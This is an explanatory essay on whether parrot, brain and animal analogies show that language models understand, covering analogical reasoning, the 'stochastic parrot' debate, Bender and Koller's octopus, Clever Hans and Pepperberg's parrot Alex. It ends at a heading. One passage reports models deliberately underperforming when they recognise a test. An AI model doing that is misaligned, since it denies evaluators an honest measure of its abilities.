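# Parrots, Brains and Insects as Analogies for AI: What They Show About Understanding and Risk

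## What an analogy can show about a machine

People often explain or judge artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it to parrots, brains and insects. A parrot usually stands for speech without understanding, a brain for real thought, and an insect for complicated behaviour that follows fixed rules. Arguments about risk also use tigers and other dangerous animals. People draw on all these comparisons to decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer, whether it could do a scientist's work, and whether it might act against its makers. Philosophers have long studied how far such a comparison can support its conclusion, and they have fairly exact answers to parts of that question.

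In March 2025, the Computer History Museum held a public debate between two researchers on whether chatbots really understand. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper, for a system that recombines words by probability without reference to meaning. She argued that chatbots learn only from the form of words, and that their output makes sense to us because we supply the meaning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. He answered that the only way to judge understanding is to probe a system and see how deep it goes. By the end, according to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he described the matter as both parrot and spark.

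Bubeck did not call the chatbot a brain, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came closer ten weeks later in a speech at the University of Toronto, which the news site The Decoder reported. He said the brain is a biological computer, "so why can't the digital computer, a digital brain ..." Bender rejected that kind of comparison in a lecture in February 2026. In her slides, which the podcast site Voices of VR quotes, she describes "the brain is a computer" as a metaphor that neuroscientists use and debate, and "the computer is a brain" as public relations. One side therefore compares this family of systems to a parrot, while the other sees it as a digital brain, at least in prospect. Both sides can read what the chatbots write, but they disagree about how the chatbots produce it, and assessing that disagreement requires knowing how developers build such a system.

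### How a language model is made

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In an example from *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a model might give "outside" a 70% probability and "inside" 5% after "It is raining". A separate procedure picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a paragraph one word (in practice, often a piece of a word) at a time. Older language models got their probabilities by counting how often each word had followed that exact sequence. Modern ones are neural networks, which can use looser relations, so a sentence about a monsoon in the training text can raise the probability of "outside" after "It is raining".

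The network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out roughly random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing documents but rather poor as an assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

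Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions carried out properly. They also collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust its parameters to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI made InstructGPT by adapting its base model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning for tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many models now accept images as well as text, and developers connect them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A model that uses such tools over many steps is called an agent.

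"It predicts the next word of human text" describes a base model well, but it is an incomplete description of a model that has also been trained on problems with checkable answers. Whether this extra training makes any difference to understanding is disputed.

The term "neural network" is itself an analogy. A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends on a brief electrical pulse. A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. In an artificial network, simple units stand in for nerve cells, and parameters set how strongly one unit affects the next, so people loosely compare parameters with synapses. The historian of science Matthew Cobb disputes the comparison, saying in Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Readers also accept an analogy without noticing when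 they take literally the claim that a model "learns" or "memorizes". Cooper and colleagues explain that practitioners use these words as technical terms, whose definitions bear little resemblance to what people do when they learn or memorize.

### How arguments by analogy work

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about a less familiar thing, the target, from a more familiar one, the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, by Paul Bartha, gives the general form: the source and target are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target plausibly has that feature too. Thomas Reid used this kind of argument in 1785 to suggest that there could be life on other planets. Like the Earth, they go round the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it not unreasonable that they had living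 creatures too.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The known likenesses between the columns make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is made up of the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. These terms build on work by John Maynard Keynes from 1921. The conclusion is always about a feature in the neutral analogy, which in Reid's argument was life.

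The likenesses in an analogy have to be relevant to its conclusion, so counting them and subtracting the differences is a bad way to grade it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, yet nobody would expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse looked for relevance within each column. In the source, the known features must have a causal link to the further feature, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that a link of the same kind may hold in the target. Reid's sunlight counts for something on this test because sunlight helps to sustain life on Earth, but it is much less clear that the moons count.

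Bartha considers Hesse's condition to be on the right track but too strict. It excludes analogies in mathematics, which don't involve causes, and Benjamin Franklin's famous, successful analogy between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that the two shared. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, only that they went together, and he called for an experiment. Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* proposes a looser condition. The source must contain a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which requires that no known difference would prevent it.

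When an analogy is used to conclude what an AI system understands or will do, the connection is nearly always causal. The way a brain works is supposed to produce understanding, and the way a parrot speaks is supposed to involve none. These analogies therefore hold only if the mechanism that produces the feature in the animal is also present in the machine. In *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, calls the output of Anthropic's model Claude a form of mimicry. He argues that similar outputs do not show that they were produced in similar ways, since a person builds a mental model through experience of the world and a language model takes in the text of the internet.

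That is a good objection to arguing from similar output alone, but it gives less support than it may seem to for concluding that the machine lacks the feature. If a machine lacks the animal's mechanism, the analogy no longer supports the claim that the machine has the feature, but the claim could still be true for some other reason. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the lines in atomic spectra by treating atoms as tuning forks. Quantum theory showed that atoms do produce these lines, but by a quite different mechanism.

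How strictly to judge an analogy also depends on its purpose. People use analogies to illustrate an idea, suggest a hypothesis or prove a conclusion, and the same sentence can be used for any of these. A poor illustration can still help, because seeing where a metaphor fails can clarify the thing it describes, as Cooper and colleagues note.

A similarity between two things can be enough to make a hypothesis worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that meperidine, a synthetic compound with a structure similar to morphine's, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed that it did.

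Analogies can also prove things, but this is rarer. Engineers can work out the stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Nobody has found a correspondence this close between a language model and a parrot or a brain. Sutskever's question about the digital brain is most useful as a hypothesis about what computers could do one day, and is not evidence of what any existing model does.

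### Four senses of "understanding"

Part of the disagreement is about the word. "Understanding" covers at least four things:

- Linking words to the world: knowing that "cup" stands for cups, and being able to use the link, for instance to pick out the cup on a table. Bender's point about learning from form alone concerns this sense. So does a remark by Pope Leo XIV that Marcus quotes with approval, "True comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation."
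- Intending to communicate: choosing words because one wants a listener to believe or do something. When Bender puts the sense of a chatbot's words down to the reader, she is denying that there is a speaker of this kind.
- Applying a concept correctly in new cases, as a pupil who understands subtraction can do sums that were not in the textbook. Bubeck's probing looks mainly for this.
- Conscious grasp: the experience of a meaning becoming clear to someone.

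A system can use concepts correctly without consciously grasping them. In a *New Yorker* article excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Just a Thought* (2025), James Somers argued that ChatGPT has no inner life and yet seems to know what it is talking about. He credits it with something like the correct use of concepts, but not with conscious grasp. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, does not separate the two. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, from June 2026, he says that chatbots are "already conscious", and his evidence is that they sometimes ask whether they are being tested, or do worse on purpose during a test. Researchers write that such a model was "aware" of the test, and Hinton argues that in ordinary speech aware means conscious. His critics answer that a model can recognize a test without experiencing anything. Hinton's inference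 does seem to have a gap, because recognizing a test is applying a concept, and it takes a further argument to show that a model that does this has experiences.

The same caution applies to evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude that the model can report on and change when asked, and compares them with the brain activity that neuroscientists call consciously accessible. If the finding holds up, it is evidence about how Claude keeps a concept available and reasons with it. By itself, it does not show that the concept is connected to anything outside the text, and whether any experience accompanies these patterns is a separate question.

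The same analogy can support opposite conclusions about different senses of understanding. A parrot sees, hears, gets hungry and wants things from the people around it, and few people would deny that it has some sort of experience. On the popular view, it lacks the link between its words and the world. So a chatbot's likeness to a parrot is a strange reason to think the chatbot has no experience. The brain comparison also has a gap. A brain that understands "cup" belongs to a body that has handled cups, and a network could compute much as a brain does without any of that history.

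### The parrot argument, step by step

Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, calls the stochastic parrot an "increasingly contested analogy". The short version that circulates in conversation is cruder than the 2021 paper, but it is a good one to practise on. Parrots repeat speech without understanding it. Language models repeat text. So language models do not understand. In Hesse's columns it looks like this:

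| | Parrot (source) | Language model (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Produces phrases that it picked up from people | Produces text after training on what people wrote |
| Negative analogy | Has a body, senses and needs | Has no living body and no hunger; some models take in images |
| Negative analogy | Hears a few people talk | Trains on an enormous quantity of text |
| Conclusion | Does not understand what it says (on the popular view) | Does not understand what it writes? |

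The argument that language models repeat text and therefore do not understand it depends on what "repeat" means. In a narrow sense, to repeat is to play back stretches of what one has heard or read. A system that could only do this would need no grasp of the content, so it is reasonable to conclude that it does not understand. But the claim that language models repeat text in this sense is factual and could turn out false. In a broad sense, to repeat is to build sentences from patterns learned from other people's words. Language models certainly do that, but so does everyone who has learned to talk, so if repeating in this sense rules out understanding, it rules it out for people too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this point as a joke in a tweet soon after ChatGPT came out: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*). Chen, Belkin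 and colleagues (2026) make it seriously in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, where they write that nothing guarantees that human intelligence is not also a sophisticated stochastic parrot.

One reply to Altman is that people learn words from others but also connect them with things they have seen, touched and done, while a language model perhaps connects words only with other words. This argument is better than the one about repetition. It concerns the link between words and the world, so it would be just as strong without the parrot analogy.

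Even in the narrow sense, repeating does not exclude understanding. An actor can recite a speech and know what it means. The case against the parrot's understanding rests on the assumption that only imitation lies behind its words. The short version of the argument therefore leaves out the premise it depends on, which is that a language model's text comes from the same kind of process that lets a parrot talk without understanding. "Models repeat text" sounds like that premise, but in the broad sense it is a much weaker claim.

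Experiments can test the argument that machines, like parrots, use words without understanding them. Experimenters can check whether a trained parrot uses a word correctly for an object it has never seen, while guarding against unintended hints from the trainer. If it does, the argument's claim about parrots does not hold for all of them. Researchers can give a machine problems whose answers appear nowhere in its training text, or change one detail of a familiar problem so that it requires an unfamiliar answer. They can also look for an internal pattern that represents some feature of the problem, alter that pattern, and see whether the answer changes to match. Success on these tests would be evidence that the machine can apply concepts, but would provide little evidence about whether it has intentions or conscious understanding. To test whether a machine connects words to the world, researchers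 would have to use something besides text, such as pictures or actions.

Bender objects to much of this. She holds that putting text in and getting text out tests only how closely a system models its training data, and that anyone who claims that a system understands must not hide the data needed to check the claim. The second point is hard to dispute, because most leading developers keep their training text private and outsiders often cannot tell whether a test problem is new to the model.

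## The phrase "stochastic parrot" and the claims made under it

Bender and three co-authors had already demanded to see the training data in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". Most of that paper is about data, money and harm, and it discusses the parrot comparison only in the sixth of its eight sections. People have since attached many claims to the phrase, and only some of them come from the paper.

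### What the 2021 paper warned about

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. One of Bender's co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major, was at the same university, and the other two, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had been working at Google. Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". As Bender, Costello and colleagues recount in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender about the phrase, Google's alarm at the paper reportedly led it to fire both women. (Google said that Gebru had resigned.)

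Language models had grown quickly. BERT, a Google model that many researchers built on, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. By 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times as many as BERT. In 2020 most people used a language model as one part of a larger system. A transcription program, for instance, would propose several strings of words that fitted the sound, and the language model would rank them by how closely they resembled its training text. None of the models named here was a chatbot. In the October 2024 interview, Bender says that she and her co-authors felt "on thin ice" when they wrote about machine-written text, because they doubted that people would want to do much with it.

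"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first raised concerns about energy use. It cited an estimate that training one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search through many network designs, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. The paper also cited an estimate that a single training run of the basic version of BERT used as much energy as a flight across America. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

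They also worried that the training text was skewed. The developers of GPT-2 used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could skew a collection further. The makers of one large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and Bender and colleagues pointed out that this also suppressed online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

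Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they feared that people would trust the output, which reads as if a person meant it, as the word of someone who could answer for it. People who talk to each other share background, know that they share it, and use words to communicate. They read any text in their language the same way, even text that nobody meant. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text has no intent to communicate behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. They described the system as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how probably these forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. One of their examples of misplaced trust was the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after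 software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

Michael Lissack, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Navigating the High Seas of AI*, complained that the paper recited possible harms "as if benefits did not matter". That overstates it a little, since the paper discusses how better language models had helped to improve captions for deaf people and asks how to keep that benefit. But it doesn't weigh the total benefits against the total harms.

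The warnings about energy and biased text would be just as serious if language models understood every word, so the claim that they understand nothing needs separate support. Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental hints from some tests of language understanding and found that models like BERT had relied on those hints. This is good evidence about those models on those tests, but it can't show that every language model, however large, will lack understanding. For that broader claim, Bender and colleagues relied on an argument about an octopus.

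### The octopus on the cable

Bender had published the argument a year earlier with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, in *Climbing Towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper won an award at the field's main conference. According to the commentary *To Dissect an Octopus*, the debate behind the paper began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their account, understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

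They then imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns. It notices which words appear in similar contexts, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends.

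One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has no idea what a rope or a coconut is and couldn't build one, but B has often greeted A's news with praise, so it does the same. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that A has made sense of a message the octopus put no meaning into. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on using them. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it has nothing useful to send.

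Laid out as an argument, this comes to:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form gets nothing from the other side of that relation.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

The bear example combines two claims. One is a prediction that a system trained on form will fail when it needs to know what words stand for. The other is that such a system would not understand even if it succeeded. An octopus that had tapped a million cables, many of them carrying stories about bears, might send A excellent advice, as ordinary chatbots can now do.

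Bender and Koller made at least one prediction that was too bold. They wrote that no language model trained on form alone could correctly complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers in the year their paper came out, without the further training that produces a chatbot. A defender can still hold that the model has no idea what three of anything is, and may be right. But the defender has to argue from the premises alone, because the failure that was supposed to illustrate them has not happened.

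### Three replies to the octopus

One reply is that information from outside language does get through the cable, because people write about the world they live in and their text keeps traces of how it is arranged. Bender herself gives an example in the interview. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and the lists for "dog" and "cat" are partly alike because both are domesticated animals and people write about them in similar ways. So a system trained only on text has picked up something true about pets. How much a model can recover this way is a question for experiments. The reply doesn't fully explain how a model could connect words to the things they refer to, though. A pattern of relations among words is like a map with no place names, which might in principle fit more than one country. A more detailed map fits fewer countries, and the text of the internet provides a very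 detailed one.

Many models now learn from captioned images as well as text, and agents run programs and read the results. In 2020, Bender and Koller considered a system trained on computer code paired with tests of what the code should do. They granted that it would have partial access to meaning if its makers had equipped it to use the tests. Developers now train models on programming tasks in a similar way. A program's error message is still text, but its content depends on what the program did. For such models the premise about training on form alone is false, so the octopus argument no longer shows that they lack meaning, though they still might. In the interview, Bender says people will believe a model contains more of a link between text and image than it really does, because they do so much of the sense-making themselves. This is a fair warning about readers, but it doesn't establish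 how much of a link there is.

In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, wrote that people need no particular sense to form concepts, drawing on the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Bender (2026) objects, in slides for a talk, that he can't show that language models are like people, with inner lives and relationships. She adds that the comparison demeans deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human, and she finds the same argument in the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. Her moral objection doesn't affect the narrower point that no single sense is necessary, which Keller's life supports. But Keller had touch, and she learned her first words with an object in one hand while her teacher spelled its name into the other, so we can learn little from her case about forming concepts without any senses.

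The remaining reply comes from the philosophy of language and concerns who determines what a word refers to. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference. In 2024 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued for similar reasons that a language model's words may refer too. Putnam also imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The track doesn't depict Churchill, because the ant has no connection to him. But when a model produces the name "Churchill", the name has a history that runs back through the model's training text to people who knew him.

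A sceptic can answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, while whether a model means anything is the point in dispute. Even if the argument from Putnam works, it shows less about the octopus than it seems to. Putnam's word referred to elms although he knew almost nothing about them. A word can therefore get its reference from the community even when the speaker cannot pick out the thing it refers to. When people ask whether a machine knows what "cup" means, they mostly want to know whether it can pick out cups.

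### Seven other claims

People who call a model "just a stochastic parrot" often mean something other than the claim about form and meaning. They use the phrase for at least seven other claims, which differ a good deal in what could count against them.

| Claim about the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It only looks up which words have followed which | Internal workings that no such record could supply |
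| It does not reason, however good its answers | Finding in it the process that reasoning is said to require |
| Its skill is a surface pattern that breaks on unfamiliar cases | Reliable success on unfamiliar cases |
| It cannot revise its beliefs, because training has ended | Lasting revision in the light of new evidence |
| It cannot answer for what it says | A change in law or custom, and perhaps in the system |
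| It has no goals | Pursuit of one outcome by varied routes, if that is what a goal is |
| It has no inner life | No test of ability |

The claim about looking up words is false, and some critics say the 2021 definition amounts to that claim. It does fit older n-gram models, which work by counting. They divide the number of times five words occurred in a row by the number of times the first four did. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 pieces of text at once, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The number of possible sequences of that length has more than 9,000 digits, so nearly every long passage it processes is new, and it can't rely on counts. Bender and colleagues recognized this difference, writing that n-gram models usually predict from five words or fewer, while newer networks capture much larger windows and can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. Still, their critics have a point about the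 famous sentence, because "haphazardly stitching together" observed sequences describes an n-gram model well but is rather misleading about GPT-3.

Researchers can test whether a model reasons only once someone has said what reasoning is. Marcus holds that it takes explicit symbols and rules, which researchers can look for inside a network. If a critic says only that the process isn't *real* reasoning, and names no process that would be, no finding could refute the claim. The good answers that models now give to hard problems refute only critics who define reasoning as giving good answers, and Marcus doesn't define it that way.

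Of the seven claims, the easiest to test is that a model's skill breaks down on unfamiliar cases, and researchers have tested it at length. Support for this claim has to come from actual failures on such cases. People sometimes argue instead that training merely adjusted the model to fit its data, but that isn't enough, because evolution adjusted human brains to fit their surroundings, and nobody concludes from this that people only seem to think.

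Whether a model's beliefs are fixed depends on how long a revision has to last. A model can take a correction in the middle of a conversation and reason from it without any change to its parameters. In most products the correction is gone by the next conversation, unless the developer has added a way to store it. The 2021 paper mentions that such models can pick up a task from a few examples or none, as GPT-3 had already shown, though it wrongly calls this retraining. The charge that the paper overlooked this ability is therefore mistaken. The paper objects to fixed knowledge on social grounds, arguing that retraining costs so much that models will go on repeating the attitudes of older text after movements such as Black Lives Matter have changed how people write.

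The claim that a model can't answer for what it says is mainly about its standing among people, so no benchmark score could refute it, though other facts do bear on it. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its words. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and it dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the footnote's test, the company was accountable for the chatbot's words, but the ruling did not raise the chatbot's own standing. New laws alone could perhaps not fully change that, because someone who makes a promise has to remember it and be able to keep it. A society that wanted to hold models to their promises would also need models with those abilities.

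An agent that tries one fix for a broken program, sees it fail and tries another is pursuing an outcome in the everyday sense. Some people conclude that this refutes the claim that such systems have no goals. Others reply that the goal belongs to the user who set the task, so the dispute becomes one about what counts as having a goal. The 2021 paper made a narrower claim, that no intent to communicate lies behind the text. An agent's persistence in fixing a program doesn't settle that claim, because trying to get a program to run is different from wanting a reader to believe something.

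The remaining claim is that language models have no inner life. Bender now means this by "stochastic parrot", though defenders of language models sometimes say that no serious critic does. She remarks in the interview that people who use the phrase as an insult take it to say that the system has no inner life, "which is true. That's what we mean by the phrase." The 2021 definition mentions meaning, intent and models of the reader but not experience, so Bender, who helped coin the phrase, now uses it more broadly. She may well be right about experience, but the octopus can't establish that language models lack it, because the octopus is lonely, curious and hyper-intelligent and still, on her account, doesn't understand English.

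### What the authors say now

A more practical objection is that the phrase is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that it described models trained only to predict the next piece of text, which are nothing like today's products. Mitchell, a co-author of the original paper, partly concedes this in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), where she applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger systems that companies build around them. She still defends its purpose. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a fluent model is intelligent, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". The inference is bad even if its conclusion happens to be true. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, a critic who favours the phrase concedes more, replacing it with "stochastic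 flocks" for agents.

Bender has mostly stood by the phrase. When interviewers objected that chatbots produce new sentences, which parrots supposedly don't, she answered that the word "stochastic" already covers this, because the system parrots things back randomly, according to a probability distribution, and so not verbatim. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single original sentence refutes the paper. But in giving it, she concedes that a system can recombine what it has read into any number of new sentences, and the word "stochastic" doesn't specify whether it does so well or badly. Bender says in the same interview that when a chatbot's words are true or useful, this is "by chance". That is hard to accept for a model that developers have also trained on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for being right.

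Emily Bender regrets the phrase's association with the bird. The paper's title includes a parrot emoji, so readers naturally thought of the animal, but she now thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is the better source for the metaphor. She says real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. Irene Pepperberg, who taught English words to grey parrots, has objected on the birds' behalf. Basing the metaphor on the verb avoids such objections, but it also removes the bird's mechanism, which we could examine and compare with the model's. Given the verb's definition, saying that a model parrots states the conclusion about the model without giving a reason for it.

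The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) writes that she has followed the phrase on social media out of interest as a linguist, because it is rare to be able to watch a coinage develop from the start. She thinks people who identify with AI took it as an insult to the machines and then began using it to insult other people.

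Sam Altman joked in a tweet that he and everyone else are stochastic parrots. Bender, a linguist, responds that people who hear or read a language they know always encounter form and meaning together and find it hard to tell them apart, whereas a language model has only the form. She also thinks Altman makes people out to be less than they are so that he can make bigger claims for his systems. In her lecture slides, Bender (2025) puts the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" under the heading of dehumanization.

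The answer about motive may be correct, but a self-serving joke can still be right. The answer from linguistics is stronger, because everyone who reads this sentence can confirm that they experience its meaning, and a description in terms of word probabilities leaves that experience out. Altman could reply that the experience might come from a process similar to the model's, and nobody knows enough about either to rule that out. But this would be a guess about people, with no more evidence than the confident denial about machines.

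Bender's best reply is perhaps one she gives to a different question in the interview. One of the interviewers mentions that people defend chatbots in schools by asking whether human teachers are any better. Bender calls this a false equivalence. She argues that when a teacher gives a wrong answer, we can ask why, where the mistake came from and what to do about it, and the replies will be quite different from those we get when a chatbot has produced a wrong string of words. She also tells her teaching assistants that "I don't know" is a good answer to a student, because the class can then go and find out.

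## What real parrots do with words, and how it was tested

The short version of the parrot argument assumes that a parrot's words mean nothing to the parrot. Researchers have tested this assumption with real birds, but it is hard to test. Psychologists learned from studying a horse that an animal can give correct answers without the ability they seem to require, and that the people testing it may not notice.

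### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, was showing visitors his horse Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read German, tell the time, name musical notes and work out the weekday of any date. He spelled words by tapping out each letter's row in a table and then its place in the row. Experienced educators judged that he was at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Many people suspected a trick, but nobody could find one, and von Osten seems to have sincerely believed that Hans's abilities were real.

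The psychologist Oskar Pfungst set Hans each kind of problem in two ways. In one, the questioner knew the answer, and in the other he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. These are some of the scores that Pfungst gives in *Clever Hans*:

| Task | Questioner did not know the answer | Questioner knew the answer |
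|---|---|---|
| Tap the number shown on a card | 8% of 49 tests correct | 98% of 42 tests correct |
| Point to a named word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Count the balls on a counting frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In one spelling test, Pfungst made sure he knew the places of only two letters in the table, "a" and "s". Hans tapped only those two letters correctly. Pfungst then looked up the letters of three other words, and Hans spelled them without a mistake.

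Hans, the horse, was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. In earlier tests with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to look round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as tests without sight. Hans had answered 72% of them correctly, so it appeared that he did not need to see the questioner.

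Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this. When he asked about cards that he himself couldn't see, Hans tapped too many times, 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10, presumably because he got no signal to stop.

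Researchers call this cueing: an animal passes a test by picking up unintended hints, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A test question that has leaked into a language model's training text can have a similar effect. Cueing can occur even when the trainer is honest and observers watch closely; a professional animal trainer had looked hard for signals and given up. Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and lost respect for him. If one accepts that explanation, no failure of this kind can be evidence that Hans lacked the ability.

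In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had published a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it does. Hans's sums are a classic application, because his impressive ability to notice small head movements explains all of them without arithmetic. Morgan later added a qualification that people who quote the canon often leave out. The rule still allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

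### How Alex learned his words

Irene Pepperberg began working with a grey parrot named Alex in June 1977. Earlier researchers had tried to teach talking birds by giving them food for each correct word, with little success. A bird that gets the same food for "key" and for "paper" has no way to learn that the words stand for different things.

Pepperberg adapted a method from Dietmar Todt, who had found that grey parrots pick up phrases quickly when they watch people talk to each other. She describes her version, model/rival training, in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* (Pepperberg, 2021). One person holds up an object that the parrot already likes and asks a second person what it is. If the second person answers correctly, the first person praises them and gives them the object. If the answer is wrong or mumbled, the first person scolds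 them and briefly hides the object. The second person is a model for the bird to copy and a rival for the object. The two people then swap roles, and the bird gets turns too. When it says "key", it gets a key. Alex later learned to say "I want" before a word to make a request. His trainers could then tell requests from names, and he could name an object that didn't interest him and then ask for a nut.

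Pepperberg and her students tested which parts of the method matter by leaving some out. Two young parrots, Alo and Kyaaro, each learned two words by the full method but failed to learn two others from audiotapes, even though the other bird learned those same words by the full method. Videotapes of the training worked no better. Another parrot, Griffin, never said the new words during 50 sessions in which a single trainer showed him objects and named them, but he said them after two or three sessions of the full method. Pepperberg thinks he had already learned the words but didn't know how to use them until he saw people use them.

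In one of these experiments, Pepperberg set out to teach Alex to recite a series of numbers in order, as small children do before they can count. She chose altered Korean number words, *il ee bam ba oo yuk chil gal*, so that he wouldn't confuse them with the English ones he already used. The trainers recited the series without connecting it to any quantity, and Alex paid attention only after they added a sheet of printed numerals. After nine months he could say the whole series whenever he heard "Say number?", but he could do nothing else with it. The trainers then tried to show him how the words matched groups of objects, but he never learned to say "il ee bam" for three things.

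Alex could use English number words to answer questions about quantities, but he only recited the Korean ones, which is what people mean by "parroting". Someone who heard only the recitation would have had no reason to suspect that he could use number words to answer questions. Pepperberg attributes the difference to training, which had connected the English words, but not the Korean ones, to objects and uses. Perhaps it also mattered that Alex already had words for these quantities and didn't need more.

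### What Alex could answer

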